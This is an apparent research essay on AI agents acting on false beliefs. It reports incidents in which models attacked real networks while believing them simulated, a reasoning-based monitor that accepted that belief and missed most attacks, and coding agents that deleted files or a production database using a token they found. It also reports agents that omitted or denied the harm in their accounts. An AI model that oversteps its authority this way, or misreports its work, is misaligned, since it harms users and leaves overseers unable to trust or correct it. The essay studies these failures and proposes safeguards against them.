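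Critics outside the company objected that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what it believes, and that a model may adopt whichever belief lets it finish the task. They suggested inserting a contrary belief to see whether the attack would stop. They also doubted that the research model's decision to stop showed progress, because it had already scanned thousands of machines and the three models had faced different situations.

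The September study largely supports these objections. In it, Anthropic regrets making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still considers the setup error part of the explanation, because it believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated network.

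The UK study supports the charge of bias. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route left must be the intended one, which assumes its own conclusion. If the errors had been random, some would have favoured the opposite conclusion. Because they all favour the same one, they do not cancel out, and an agent with this bias can reason for longer without getting closer to the truth.

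Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. Models may learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training tasks are simulations. Every run of the model would then rely on the same judgment, so the exposure would be much larger than in any single run.

Training can apparently reduce the bias. The researchers compared Mythos 5 with a version that had more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

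### The monitor that accepted the same belief

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have detected the attacks. One monitor is a language model that reviews records of an agent's work afterward, including its written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore permitted. When it was given only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

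The monitor was meant to check the agent, but it accepted the agent's belief that the network was simulated. Always hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model only when it could read that model's reasoning, where the model had written that it was doing harm. It flagged nothing when the reasoning was hidden. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either run raised a flag, would have caught both attacks, though probably with more false alarms.

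Other safeguards depended less on the model's account of itself. The company's public products have filters that block cyberattacks, and these would have stopped all three attacks it studied in depth. Newer monitors that interrupt a model when it tries to leave its test environment reliably caught the behaviour. A third safeguard, which reviews each action before an agent carries it out, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, whose attack looked unusually like a legitimate exercise.

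### How far to trust the replays

A replay starts in the middle of a run, so the model's context already includes its earlier misbehavior. That history, rather than the edit under test, may cause some of the harmful actions. In longer replays, another Claude model invented the results of each action, which may have differed from what a real network would return.

Language models also graded most of the answers. The researchers read many of the flagged answers but could not check them all, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than single percentages. The effect of moving the reminder is therefore better supported than the finding that the model described 72% of outputs as simulated. The replays are also correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of replays. Anthropic notes that further samples from the same actions would add little precision. Most of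 the detailed evidence about Mythos 5 comes from one run.

Tests that start from the beginning avoid the problem of a tainted history. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had indicated that at least part of the situation was fake. But it was right, because the exercise was simulated, so the result cannot show whether it had weighed the evidence fairly.

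The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the analysis so far comes from the company whose models caused the incidents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's account of such risks for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal risk report.

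## Incident records from coding agents and large automated systems

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, lost nearly all the files in a project because the agent was wrong about one folder. He had asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports that the agent correctly said it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July.

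### The folder that did not exist

The command to create the folder failed, but the agent took it to have worked. If the destination of a Windows move command is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing of that name exists, Windows gives the file that name instead. With three files and a folder meant to be called "project", the steps look like this:

| Command | What the agent believed | What had happened |
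|---|---|---|
| Create folder "project" | The folder exists | There is no folder |
| Move A to "project" | A is in the folder | A is now a file called "project" |
| Move B to "project" | A and B are in the folder | B has replaced A |
| Move C to "project" | All three are in the folder | C has replaced B |

Only the last file survived. The first move just renamed a file, so the agent could have tested its belief any time before the second move without losing anything.

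Looking for the new folder right after trying to create it would have revealed the failure. Gupta's analysis calls this a "read-after-write" check. Waiting for an error message might not have worked because, according to the agent's later admission on Slashdot, the command had "likely failed silently".

Gemini CLI checked its work, but in the wrong folder. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay based partly on the transcript, reports that the agent listed the original folder, found no files there, and declared this stage complete. That folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another, so finding it empty was no evidence either way. The models in Anthropic's security tests saw the relevant evidence and explained it away, whereas Gemini CLI never checked where the files had gone.

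When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to retrieve the files from the folder, which had never existed. Its recovery plan relied on the same belief as the original moves, that the folder existed, so the plan could not work when Gupta needed it. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt a repair, since it might do more damage.

How the loss happened is less certain than the loss itself. A Hacker News commenter, in a discussion copied on frontpage, quotes Gupta's warning that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had analysed them with the help of AI.

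### Many files in one command

A user of the code editor Cursor describes a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent had to rename hundreds of images while keeping their numbers. It wrote a loop that relied on a feature of bash, a program that interprets typed commands, but the user's Mac ran the loop in another such program, zsh. There the feature returned nothing, so every image received the same name and replaced the one before it. The 883 images became one file of about 50 KB.

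Gemini CLI could have checked the result of each move before making the next, but the agent in this incident ran all 883 renames as a loop in one command and saw no results until the loop had finished. A limit of ten commands, for example, would not have helped, because the whole loop would have counted as one.

A reply on the forum advises asking the agent to print the planned renames before carrying out any of them, and to check that no two new names are the same. That dry run would have shown 883 identical names. The user could not have stepped in partway, because such loops run too fast. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported in September 2026 on a since-deleted Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, about 470 a second.

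### One guess and one deletion

In April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup, with a single request. The company had asked the agent to fix a minor problem in its staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. According to *'I guessed instead of verifying'* in Tom's Guide, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided that a storage volume was the problem. It found an access token in the company's code and used it to tell the hosting provider, Railway, to delete the volume. The whole episode took nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

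When the founder confronted it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It could have checked that guess first by looking up which services used the volume.

The company needed a limit on how much a single action could destroy. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have set one, as would backups in an account the agent could not reach. Limiting the number of actions would not have prevented the loss, because the agent needed only one. Working in stages would not have helped either, because the first stage would have done all the damage. The data and the backups looked like two safeguards, but deleting the volume destroyed both, which made it a minimal cut set by itself.

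Other single commands have done comparable damage even though the agent wasn't guessing about the target. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, an agent had moved a folder and tried to delete the empty original. It nested the quotation marks incorrectly, so Windows ran it as a command to delete the whole drive. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows.

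### Copies of empty files

Sometimes the obvious check passes even though the belief it tests is false. Apple's iCloud can keep a document online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. A user of Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, reported that the agent had copied such placeholders elsewhere and then deleted the originals. Comparing the copies with the originals would have shown no difference, because both were empty. The agent needed to check whether the originals had any content.

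Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident offline, along with a control version that was identical except that it lacked the hazard. They ran two commercial coding agents on the rebuilt incident three times each, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both agents deleted the files every time, and neither lost any files in the control version. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake, though they tested it in their own agent program rather than a commercial one.

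### What the incident collections count

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They studied the impact of 207 of them: 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. Among the reports that show how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%.

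An agent that carries on after such a mistake stakes more on the same bad judgment. In reports that show when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, so people often caught harm that the agent had missed. Even so, in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover the files or secrets involved.

The same researchers built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. The file system automates the check that Gemini CLI skipped, and it doesn't require the agent to suspect a problem.

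For a second collection, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues that users had filed on the code-sharing site GitHub about 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 134 involved destructive operations. Only one was labeled "environment hallucination", which covers an agent acting on files or folders that do not exist. False beliefs of this kind may be more common than this count suggests, because users can see which files are gone but often can't see what the agent believed when it deleted them.

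One of their cases shows how long a bad assumption can go unnoticed when nothing breaks. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent never checked the size of the data and chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of about $30.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of systems, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Many are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, and 184 records involve harm to a real person or organisation. In 92 records the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm.

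The catalogue behind the iCloud test, published in November 2026, comes closest to classifying incidents by what the agent got wrong. In it, Wang and colleagues sorted 199 incidents by cause. Their "wrong target" class covers agents that acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount, as PocketOS's agent did. This class accounts for 25 of the 199 incidents (13%), but 23 of the 72 that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations (32%). Malicious instructions planted in web pages or emails account for 82 of the 199 incidents but only 2 of those 72. Researchers often demonstrate such attacks, but most of the harm in ordinary use came from agents doing their assigned work.

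These labels depend partly on judgment. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55. The class also mixes false beliefs with slips such as a mistyped path.

The rebuilt incidents, unlike lists of reports, let the researchers see what each agent had read before it did harm. An earlier tool output had revealed the hazard in 64 (39%) of 164 harmful runs by two models. The agent did not name the hazard in its own text before acting in any of the 164 runs. In the other 100 runs, reading the earlier outputs more closely would not have been enough, and the agent would have had to investigate further to find the hazard.

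Warnings helped when they were specific. The researchers added a note after every tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would erase the live database. On the incidents that each model repeated most often, harm then occurred in 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in at most 62% of runs for the other four models. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of runs. Someone must already know about a hazard to write a specific warning about it.

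### What the counts leave out

None of these four collections gives a failure rate for agents, because none records how often agents did similar work without trouble. If users report 23 deletions of the wrong target, the agents may have made ten thousand deletions or ten million. The catalogue contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, but over the same period more people used agents and more journalists wrote about them.

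Unlike the incident lists, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many sessions it examined. In 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, it found 16,118 episodes where a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost time or trust but suffered no irreversible damage, so the deletions in the incident lists are far from typical. However, the study counts only problems that developers noticed and mentioned to the agent, so it would miss a false belief that nobody has discovered yet. A language model labelled the severity of the damage, and its labels matched the experts' verdict only 64% of the time.

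Records of near misses are even scarcer. If an agent wrongly believes that a folder exists but happens to check before moving anything, nobody files a complaint. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, test idle pumps on a schedule and record the faults they find.

The collections also can't show how often an agent took many actions based on one belief. Kumar and colleagues give each event one record, however many files or victims it involved, so an agent that destroys 883 images through one mistake counts the same as an agent that destroys one. They set out to record what authority each agent had and whether the harm was reversible, but found that too few sources included this information. Estimating correlated exposure from such records would require knowing what the agent believed, how many actions it took on that belief, and how long it took someone to notice.

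The agent's belief is the hardest of these to establish afterwards, because many reports rely on the agent's own explanation. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. The PocketOS agent's confession is plausible because it fits what the agent did, but the model wrote it after the event, in answer to an angry question.

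Older automated systems have left fuller records. After large failures, public inquiries and the companies have published what the system assumed, how many decisions relied on that assumption, and the dates. The three systems below were not language-model agents. Their failures are among the worst of their kind, so they can show how such losses grow but not how common they are.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

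Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. When recipients did not supply their old payslips, the scheme spread the income evenly across the fortnights and demanded repayment on that basis.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claims benefits, correctly reporting no income, in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and averaging produces a debt they do not owe.

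The scheme relied on a factual judgment that people earned about the same every fortnight, which was true for only some of them. It also relied on a legal judgment that an average was enough to prove a debt. Because the legal judgment was wrong, every debt that rested on averaging alone was invalid. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

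The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped the scheme. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, but the government kept using averages to calculate other people's debts.

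The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. It announced refunds in 2020 and later paid compensation. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. It recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body to audit such systems.

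Officials could have caught the factual error early by auditing a random hundred recipients. Comparing the averages with real payslips would have shown how often the averages were wrong. They could have caught the legal error without a sample by getting an answer to the lawyers' question before sending the first letter.

### Zillow's price forecast

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It based each offer on what it expected the home to sell for a few months later, then made some repairs and resold the home. Some forecasting errors affected only one home, such as failing to notice a damp cellar, but the forecasts also shared an error because they all depended on where the housing market was heading.

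Buying more homes reduces only the errors that are separate for each home. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 10% of a home's price, and the error shared by all homes has a standard deviation of 5%. Averaged over 10,000 homes, the separate errors shrink to 0.1%, while the shared error stays at 5%. The correlation between the errors in two forecasts is 0.2, so buying 10,000 homes reduces the average error only about as much as buying 5 homes with independent errors would.

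Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, about 105 a day, and sold 3,032. In its letter to shareholders that November, the company said it had paid more for many homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down its inventory of homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter. At the end of September it owned about 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy about 8,200 more, so the write-down and expected loss together came to roughly $30,000 a home.

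Zillow took months to detect errors in its price forecasts because it first had to repair and sell the homes. It kept buying during those months, and every purchase relied on a forecast it had not yet checked against a sale price.

Zillow had a warning in the second quarter, when its forecasts were wrong in its favour. The homes it sold that quarter returned 5.76%, although the business aimed roughly to break even on each, because prices had risen faster than the company expected. An agent that checks its forecasts only when it loses money would have ignored this error of nearly six points, but it was as much evidence against the forecast as a loss of the same size. For the fourth quarter, Zillow expected to lose between 5% and 7% on each home.

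The company concluded that it could not forecast prices well enough to continue at scale, so it closed the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It recovered most of what it had paid for the homes because it could still resell them.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers and receives frequent updates on new threats. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed the computers that installed it, 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which works out to an average of about 109,000 crashed computers a minute.

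The company's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, while the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. The program that checked updates before release was written on the assumption that all 21 would be supplied, so it passed the faulty rule. When a customer's computer tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

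CrowdStrike trusted that checking program partly because four earlier releases of the same type had gone well. But the rules in those releases accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the software had never needed to read it. Their success was not evidence about that field, just as Gemini CLI's empty folder was not evidence about the missing one. The mismatch had existed since February, and nobody outside the company seems to have warned about it.

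Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet installed it. Many of the others crashed again each time they started, and staff had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike reported six days later that over 97% were working again. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike added checks on the number of fields and on what its software may read. It also began to release such updates in stages, as it already did for new versions of the software, and let customers control when they receive them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed.

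### Speed, delay and reversibility

| Case | Pattern of sharing | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | One early belief behind a series of moves | A result after every move | All files but the last overwritten |
| Cursor rename | One belief behind 883 renames | One command, no result until the end | No backup found |
| PocketOS | One guess behind one deletion | 9 seconds | Backups deleted with the data |
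| Robodebt | One legal premise behind debts for about 433,000 people | Over four years | Money refundable, other harm not |
| Zillow Offers | One market forecast behind thousands of purchases, plus separate errors | About 105 homes a day, months before resale | Homes resold at a loss |
| CrowdStrike | One update, passed by one faulty check, on 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Repairs machine by machine |

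Robodebt was by far the slowest of the large systems. It made unlawful claims against an average of about 270 people a day, fewer than CrowdStrike's update reached in a fifth of a second, but it did enormous harm because it ran for so long. The two systems needed different remedies. Nobody could have reacted fast enough to save most of the computers CrowdStrike's update reached, so the company would have had to limit the size of the first release in advance. Australian officials had four years to stop Robodebt and received several clear warnings, but they treated each overturned debt as a mistake in one person's case.

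## Budgets proposed for agents, and a worked scheme

Most controls on AI agents judge one case at a time, a weakness they share with the appeals tribunals in Robodebt. In 2026 several researchers proposed giving agents a budget instead. Each action uses part of the budget, and the agent has to stop or ask when the budget runs out.

Suppose an agent plans to delete 400 old databases. If its belief that the backup is current is false, each deletion loses 2 units of value. The agent is 95% confident in the belief, so each deletion has an expected loss of 0.1 units. A check that blocks any single action with an expected loss above 1 unit would allow all 400. Yet all 400 deletions depend on the same belief, so the agent has a 5% chance of losing 800 units.

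### A reserve for every action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows the idea of a reserve from insurance. Before an agent acts, a separate program compares the action with a safer substitute that a contract fixed in advance, such as logging a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out. The program then sets a price:

reserve = estimated extra risk compared with the substitute + safety margin

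If the budget covers the reserve, the program deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise it carries out the substitute or asks a person. It does not return the reserve to the budget, even if nothing goes wrong.

The estimate of risk gives large losses more weight than an average would. In a companion paper, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses this measure as the reference case:

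risk = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss))

A higher γ means more caution. With γ at 0.01, a single deletion has a risk of 0.10 units, so 400 deletions calculated separately have a total risk of 40. If the losses either all occur or all fail to occur, the combined risk is 501. The program therefore calculates the risk of the 400th deletion correctly only if it includes the 399 earlier deletions that depend on the same backup.

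Chen's guarantee holds even when losses are dependent because, like Shabadi and Alur's bound, it only adds up probabilities. Suppose each action has some chance, given everything that has happened so far, that its extra loss will exceed its reserve. If these chances add up to no more than 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that total losses never exceed total reserves.

This conservative bound covers a shared cause, but it requires large reserves. If the allowed risk is split evenly over 400 deletions, each can have only a 0.0125% chance of a shortfall. The backup's 5% chance of being bad exceeds that limit, so the program has to reserve the full 2 units for every deletion, or 800 in total. The guarantee fails if the program shares the agent's mistake. For example, if it reads the same misleading log, it will set all 400 reserves too low.

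Chen tested the system on 360 recorded database runs by three models, in four scenarios that included confusion over backups. In this test, the budget mainly determined whether the agents could take the most destructive action. Budgets up to 5,250 prevented all losses, but only by blocking every action that would have drawn on the budget. At 6,250 the agents could modify some data, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500 they could delete a table, and they carried out the destructive action in 53% of runs. The average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without any limit.

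It was more selective in a simulation of customer refunds. A budget of 400 let through 63% of the agent's actions, weighted by how much authority they required, and the average loss was $52, compared with $302 without a limit.

The refund tests also exposed a loophole. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons were each too small to need a reserve, so the agent could still give away $500. Chen closed the loophole by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and calculating the reserve for the whole group before any payment in it goes ahead. But if an agent misreads the refund policy and sends $50 to each of ten customers, each payment falls into a separate group. Chen's contracts could group actions by the belief behind them, but Chen did not test this.

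### One account for a fleet of agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) address shared causes more directly in *The Irreversibility Budget*. In their simulation, a price alert prompted fifty purchasing agents to buy at about the same time. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, but the company would tolerate only $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. They propose a single budget shared by all the agents. Each purchase deducts the loss that would probably remain after cancellations and refunds. The program that manages the budget sets the deductions, so an agent can't understate its own risk.

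| Control | Loss compared with the company's limit |
|---|---|
| A separate check on each purchase | 2.4 times |
| Stop everything once losses reach the limit, with no delay | 1.03 times |
| The same, with a delay as long as the buying rush | 2.2 times |
| Shared budget | 0.48 times |

With a thousand agents, separate checks allowed losses of 48 times the limit, while the shared budget stayed near 0.48.

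The budget adds the agents' purchases together, so it works well when a shared cause makes many of them act at once, unless that cause also makes each purchase harder to undo. In another simulation, the alert reduced how much of a purchase the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. The account still charged the old prices, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the prices during the rush helped only if the program detected the rush almost immediately. Losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs when detection took a tenth of the rush, and detection did not help at all when it took a fifth. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing that accounts for such dependence the central open problem.

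The account charges each action its value at risk at 95%, which can be far too low. That value is zero for each of the 400 deletions, so the account would charge nothing for all of them. The paper acknowledges that this measure can understate combined losses, and mentions expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, as an alternative. That would charge each deletion 2 units, or 800 in total. This total can't understate the expected shortfall of the whole set, however the losses are correlated.

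Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether real agents respond alike to a shared cause. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted malicious instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action in response. A false log entry might not spread as reliably as an instruction, but it could reach many agents in the same way.

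### Budgets based on expected loss

The "agentic autonomy budget" that Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes for software work has three parts: money, risk and human attention. For each possible plan, an organisation would calculate

expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

and choose the plan with the highest result, subject to fixed rules on security and reliability. The weights λ, μ and ν express how much the organisation cares about each part.

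A person who spent three minutes approving each of the 400 deletions would need 20 hours and would see the same small risk every time. Spending half an hour checking the backup would be far more useful.

The formula does not account for shared causes, because the plan's expected loss is 40 units whether the deletions depend on one backup or 400. But Bhati lists the reach of a possible failure among the things to budget for, so a fixed rule could limit it. Bhati also asks when an extra agent adds reliability and when it only repeats the first agent's errors, and warns that tests built on an agent's own assumptions provide little independent evidence. The paper presents the budget as a hypothesis and reports no experiments on it.

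Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a Bayesian framework for deciding how much to automate. They write the expected loss from a decision as

P(failure) × P(harm given failure and the degree of automation) × average severity of harm

More automation saves labour but lets more failures through. The best degree of automation is the point where a little more would add as much expected harm as it saves in costs.

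In their example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, and the system makes a mistake on 3% of them. With high automation, 85% of the mistakes cause harm; with human review, 15% do. If each harmful mistake costs $50,000, the expected monthly loss is $1,275,000 with high automation and $225,000 with review. If review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is still $950,000 a month better off with it on average.

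The lender gets these totals by multiplying the loss per decision by 1,000. This gives the correct average but doesn't show the effect of a shared cause. If the mistakes are independent, about 25 cause harm in a typical month. If they all come from one data source that fails in 3% of months, the lender loses $42.5 million in those months and nothing in the rest. Srivastava and Sah say that an agent's failures may build up over many actions before anyone detects them, but their formula does not model this.

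Srivastava and Sah illustrate the framework with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. From that loss they infer a 98% chance that the release would fail. But this treats one very bad day as the average outcome, so the estimate is a poor measure of how risky the release looked beforehand. A simpler calculation shows the value of fast detection. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. They leave tests of the framework on real data to future work.

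Insurers face the same problem across many customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (June 2026) proposes setting premiums from records of what each agent did and calling in a person only when the expected loss justifies it. Experts accepted 295 of its 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the labels but does not show how losses would coincide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that standard insurance methods help least when one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. It considers this risk low or manageable for now but expects that to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers.

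### A budget for each judgment

A budget could instead group actions by the belief they depend on. The illustrative scheme below combines known parts, but nobody appears to have tested them together. It needs a record of which actions depend on which belief, a cap on the expected loss from acting on each belief, and a test that can raise or lower the agent's confidence.

In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a version of the record for agents that share a memory. Each entry lists the entries it came from. If someone withdraws a belief, the program finds everything derived from it, marks those entries unusable, and calls for undoing any resulting actions that can be reversed. In 24 simulated refund cases, agents using the system caused no harm with any of the five models tested.

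Suppose the principal caps the expected loss on any one judgment at 5 units, a figure it might derive from the Kelly rule or from the largest loss it can absorb. Each of the 400 deletions has an expected loss of 0.1 units, so the agent may carry out only 50 of them.

The agent now runs a restore test that passes every good backup and catches 90% of bad ones. If the backup passes, the agent's confidence should rise to

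0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.995

All 400 deletions then have a combined expected loss of about 4.2 units, which is below the cap:

| | Confidence | Expected loss per deletion | Deletions allowed | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 95% | 0.1 | 50 | 100 |
| After a pass | 99.5% | 0.0105 | 400 | 800 |

If the backup fails the test, the agent deletes nothing. It should run the test before deleting anything, since the first 50 items deleted would be lost if the backup were bad. If it has already deleted some items, the program must recalculate the expected loss from those deletions when the confidence changes. Under Chen's rule of never returning a reserve, the first 50 deletions would have used up the whole budget, and passing the test would release none of it.

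A running total of expected losses would also have stopped the agent at 50 deletions, without any record of beliefs. But it would treat 50 deletions that rely on one backup the same as 50 that rely on separate backups, because the expected loss is 5 units in both cases. With one backup, the agent has a 5% chance of losing 100 units, while with separate backups it has less than a 0.1% chance of losing more than 16.

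Grouping by judgment makes it possible to limit the worst case. The cap on expected loss isn't enough, because it lets the stake grow with the agent's confidence. After the test, 800 units still depend on one backup. A principal that can't accept losing that much also needs an exposure cap. With a cap of 300 units, the agent could make 150 deletions and would then have to wait until it knew they had gone well.

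Capping the sum of all possible losses instead would be too strict when the beliefs are independent. Suppose eight independent backups cover 50 databases each. The possible losses still add up to 800 units, but the chance of losing 300 or more is only about 0.6%. A cap on each judgment would let all eight groups proceed, with a combined expected loss of 40 units. The principal would still need an overall limit, because an agent could otherwise stay within every cap while relying on hundreds of doubtful beliefs.

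The groups also show which test is worth most. Suppose the agent plans 20 other deletions that rest on its belief that a customer has left. It is only 80% confident of that, and each deletion again loses 2 units if the belief is false:

| Belief | Actions | Expected loss per action | Expected loss in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is current | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |
| The customer has left | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |

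A test that catches 90% of errors would prevent an expected loss of 36 units if the agent used it on the backup, but only 7.2 units on the customer. An agent that looked for the riskiest single action would still check on the customer first.

### When the agent leaves out the judgment that matters

Like de Kleer's truth maintenance system, the record covers only what the agent writes down. If the agent wrongly assumes that the server's data is old and doesn't record that assumption, it will test the backup and then take a live service offline. The agent might also list 400 beliefs, one for each customer's backup, even though a single job made all the backups. Each belief would then carry an expected loss of 0.1, and the cap would never apply. Splitting a refund into ten coupons exploits the same loophole.

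Agents did leave out such links in experiments. In one group of tests by Li and colleagues, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed every case under all nine memory systems, including MemTX. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the agent did not record where the information had come from, so the program had nothing to trace. MemTX's strictest check before an irreversible action requires only that the memory contain at least one fully checked belief, which may be unrelated to that action.

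*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, recommends recording critical assumptions without trying to capture every background belief. It also advises organisations to test whether withdrawing an assumption works. For example, a company could plant a false belief in a practice run, withdraw it, and check whether the program finds every action that depended on it.

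Some limits work without a list of beliefs. Suppose a program outside the agent allows 20 deletions an hour, and someone normally notices a missing database within two hours. Then about 40 deletions, or 80 units, are at risk at any time, whichever belief is wrong. The program could also limit irreversible losses to 100 units a day, as in the shared account for purchasing agents. These limits are crude, since they would also delay 400 deletions that each had their own well-tested backup. The rate limit also depends on someone noticing the damage, but the daily limit still slows the agent if nobody does.

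### When the confidence is wrong too

Whatever misled the agent about the backup may also have made it too confident. If it should be 80% confident instead of 95%, the 50 deletions that the cap allows have an expected loss of 20 units, four times the limit. Even if the backup passes the restore test, the expected loss for all 400 deletions is still about 19.5 units, while the agent calculates 4.2.

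Errors of this size are realistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models from late 2025 to review finished attempts at 100 software tasks, each attempt made by an agent running on the same model:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

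The predictions also did little to separate successful attempts from failed ones. A successful attempt got a higher score than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence usually fell as the GPT and Claude agents worked, but about equally in successful and failed runs. A budget that shrank whenever the agent became less confident would therefore slow down both kinds of run.

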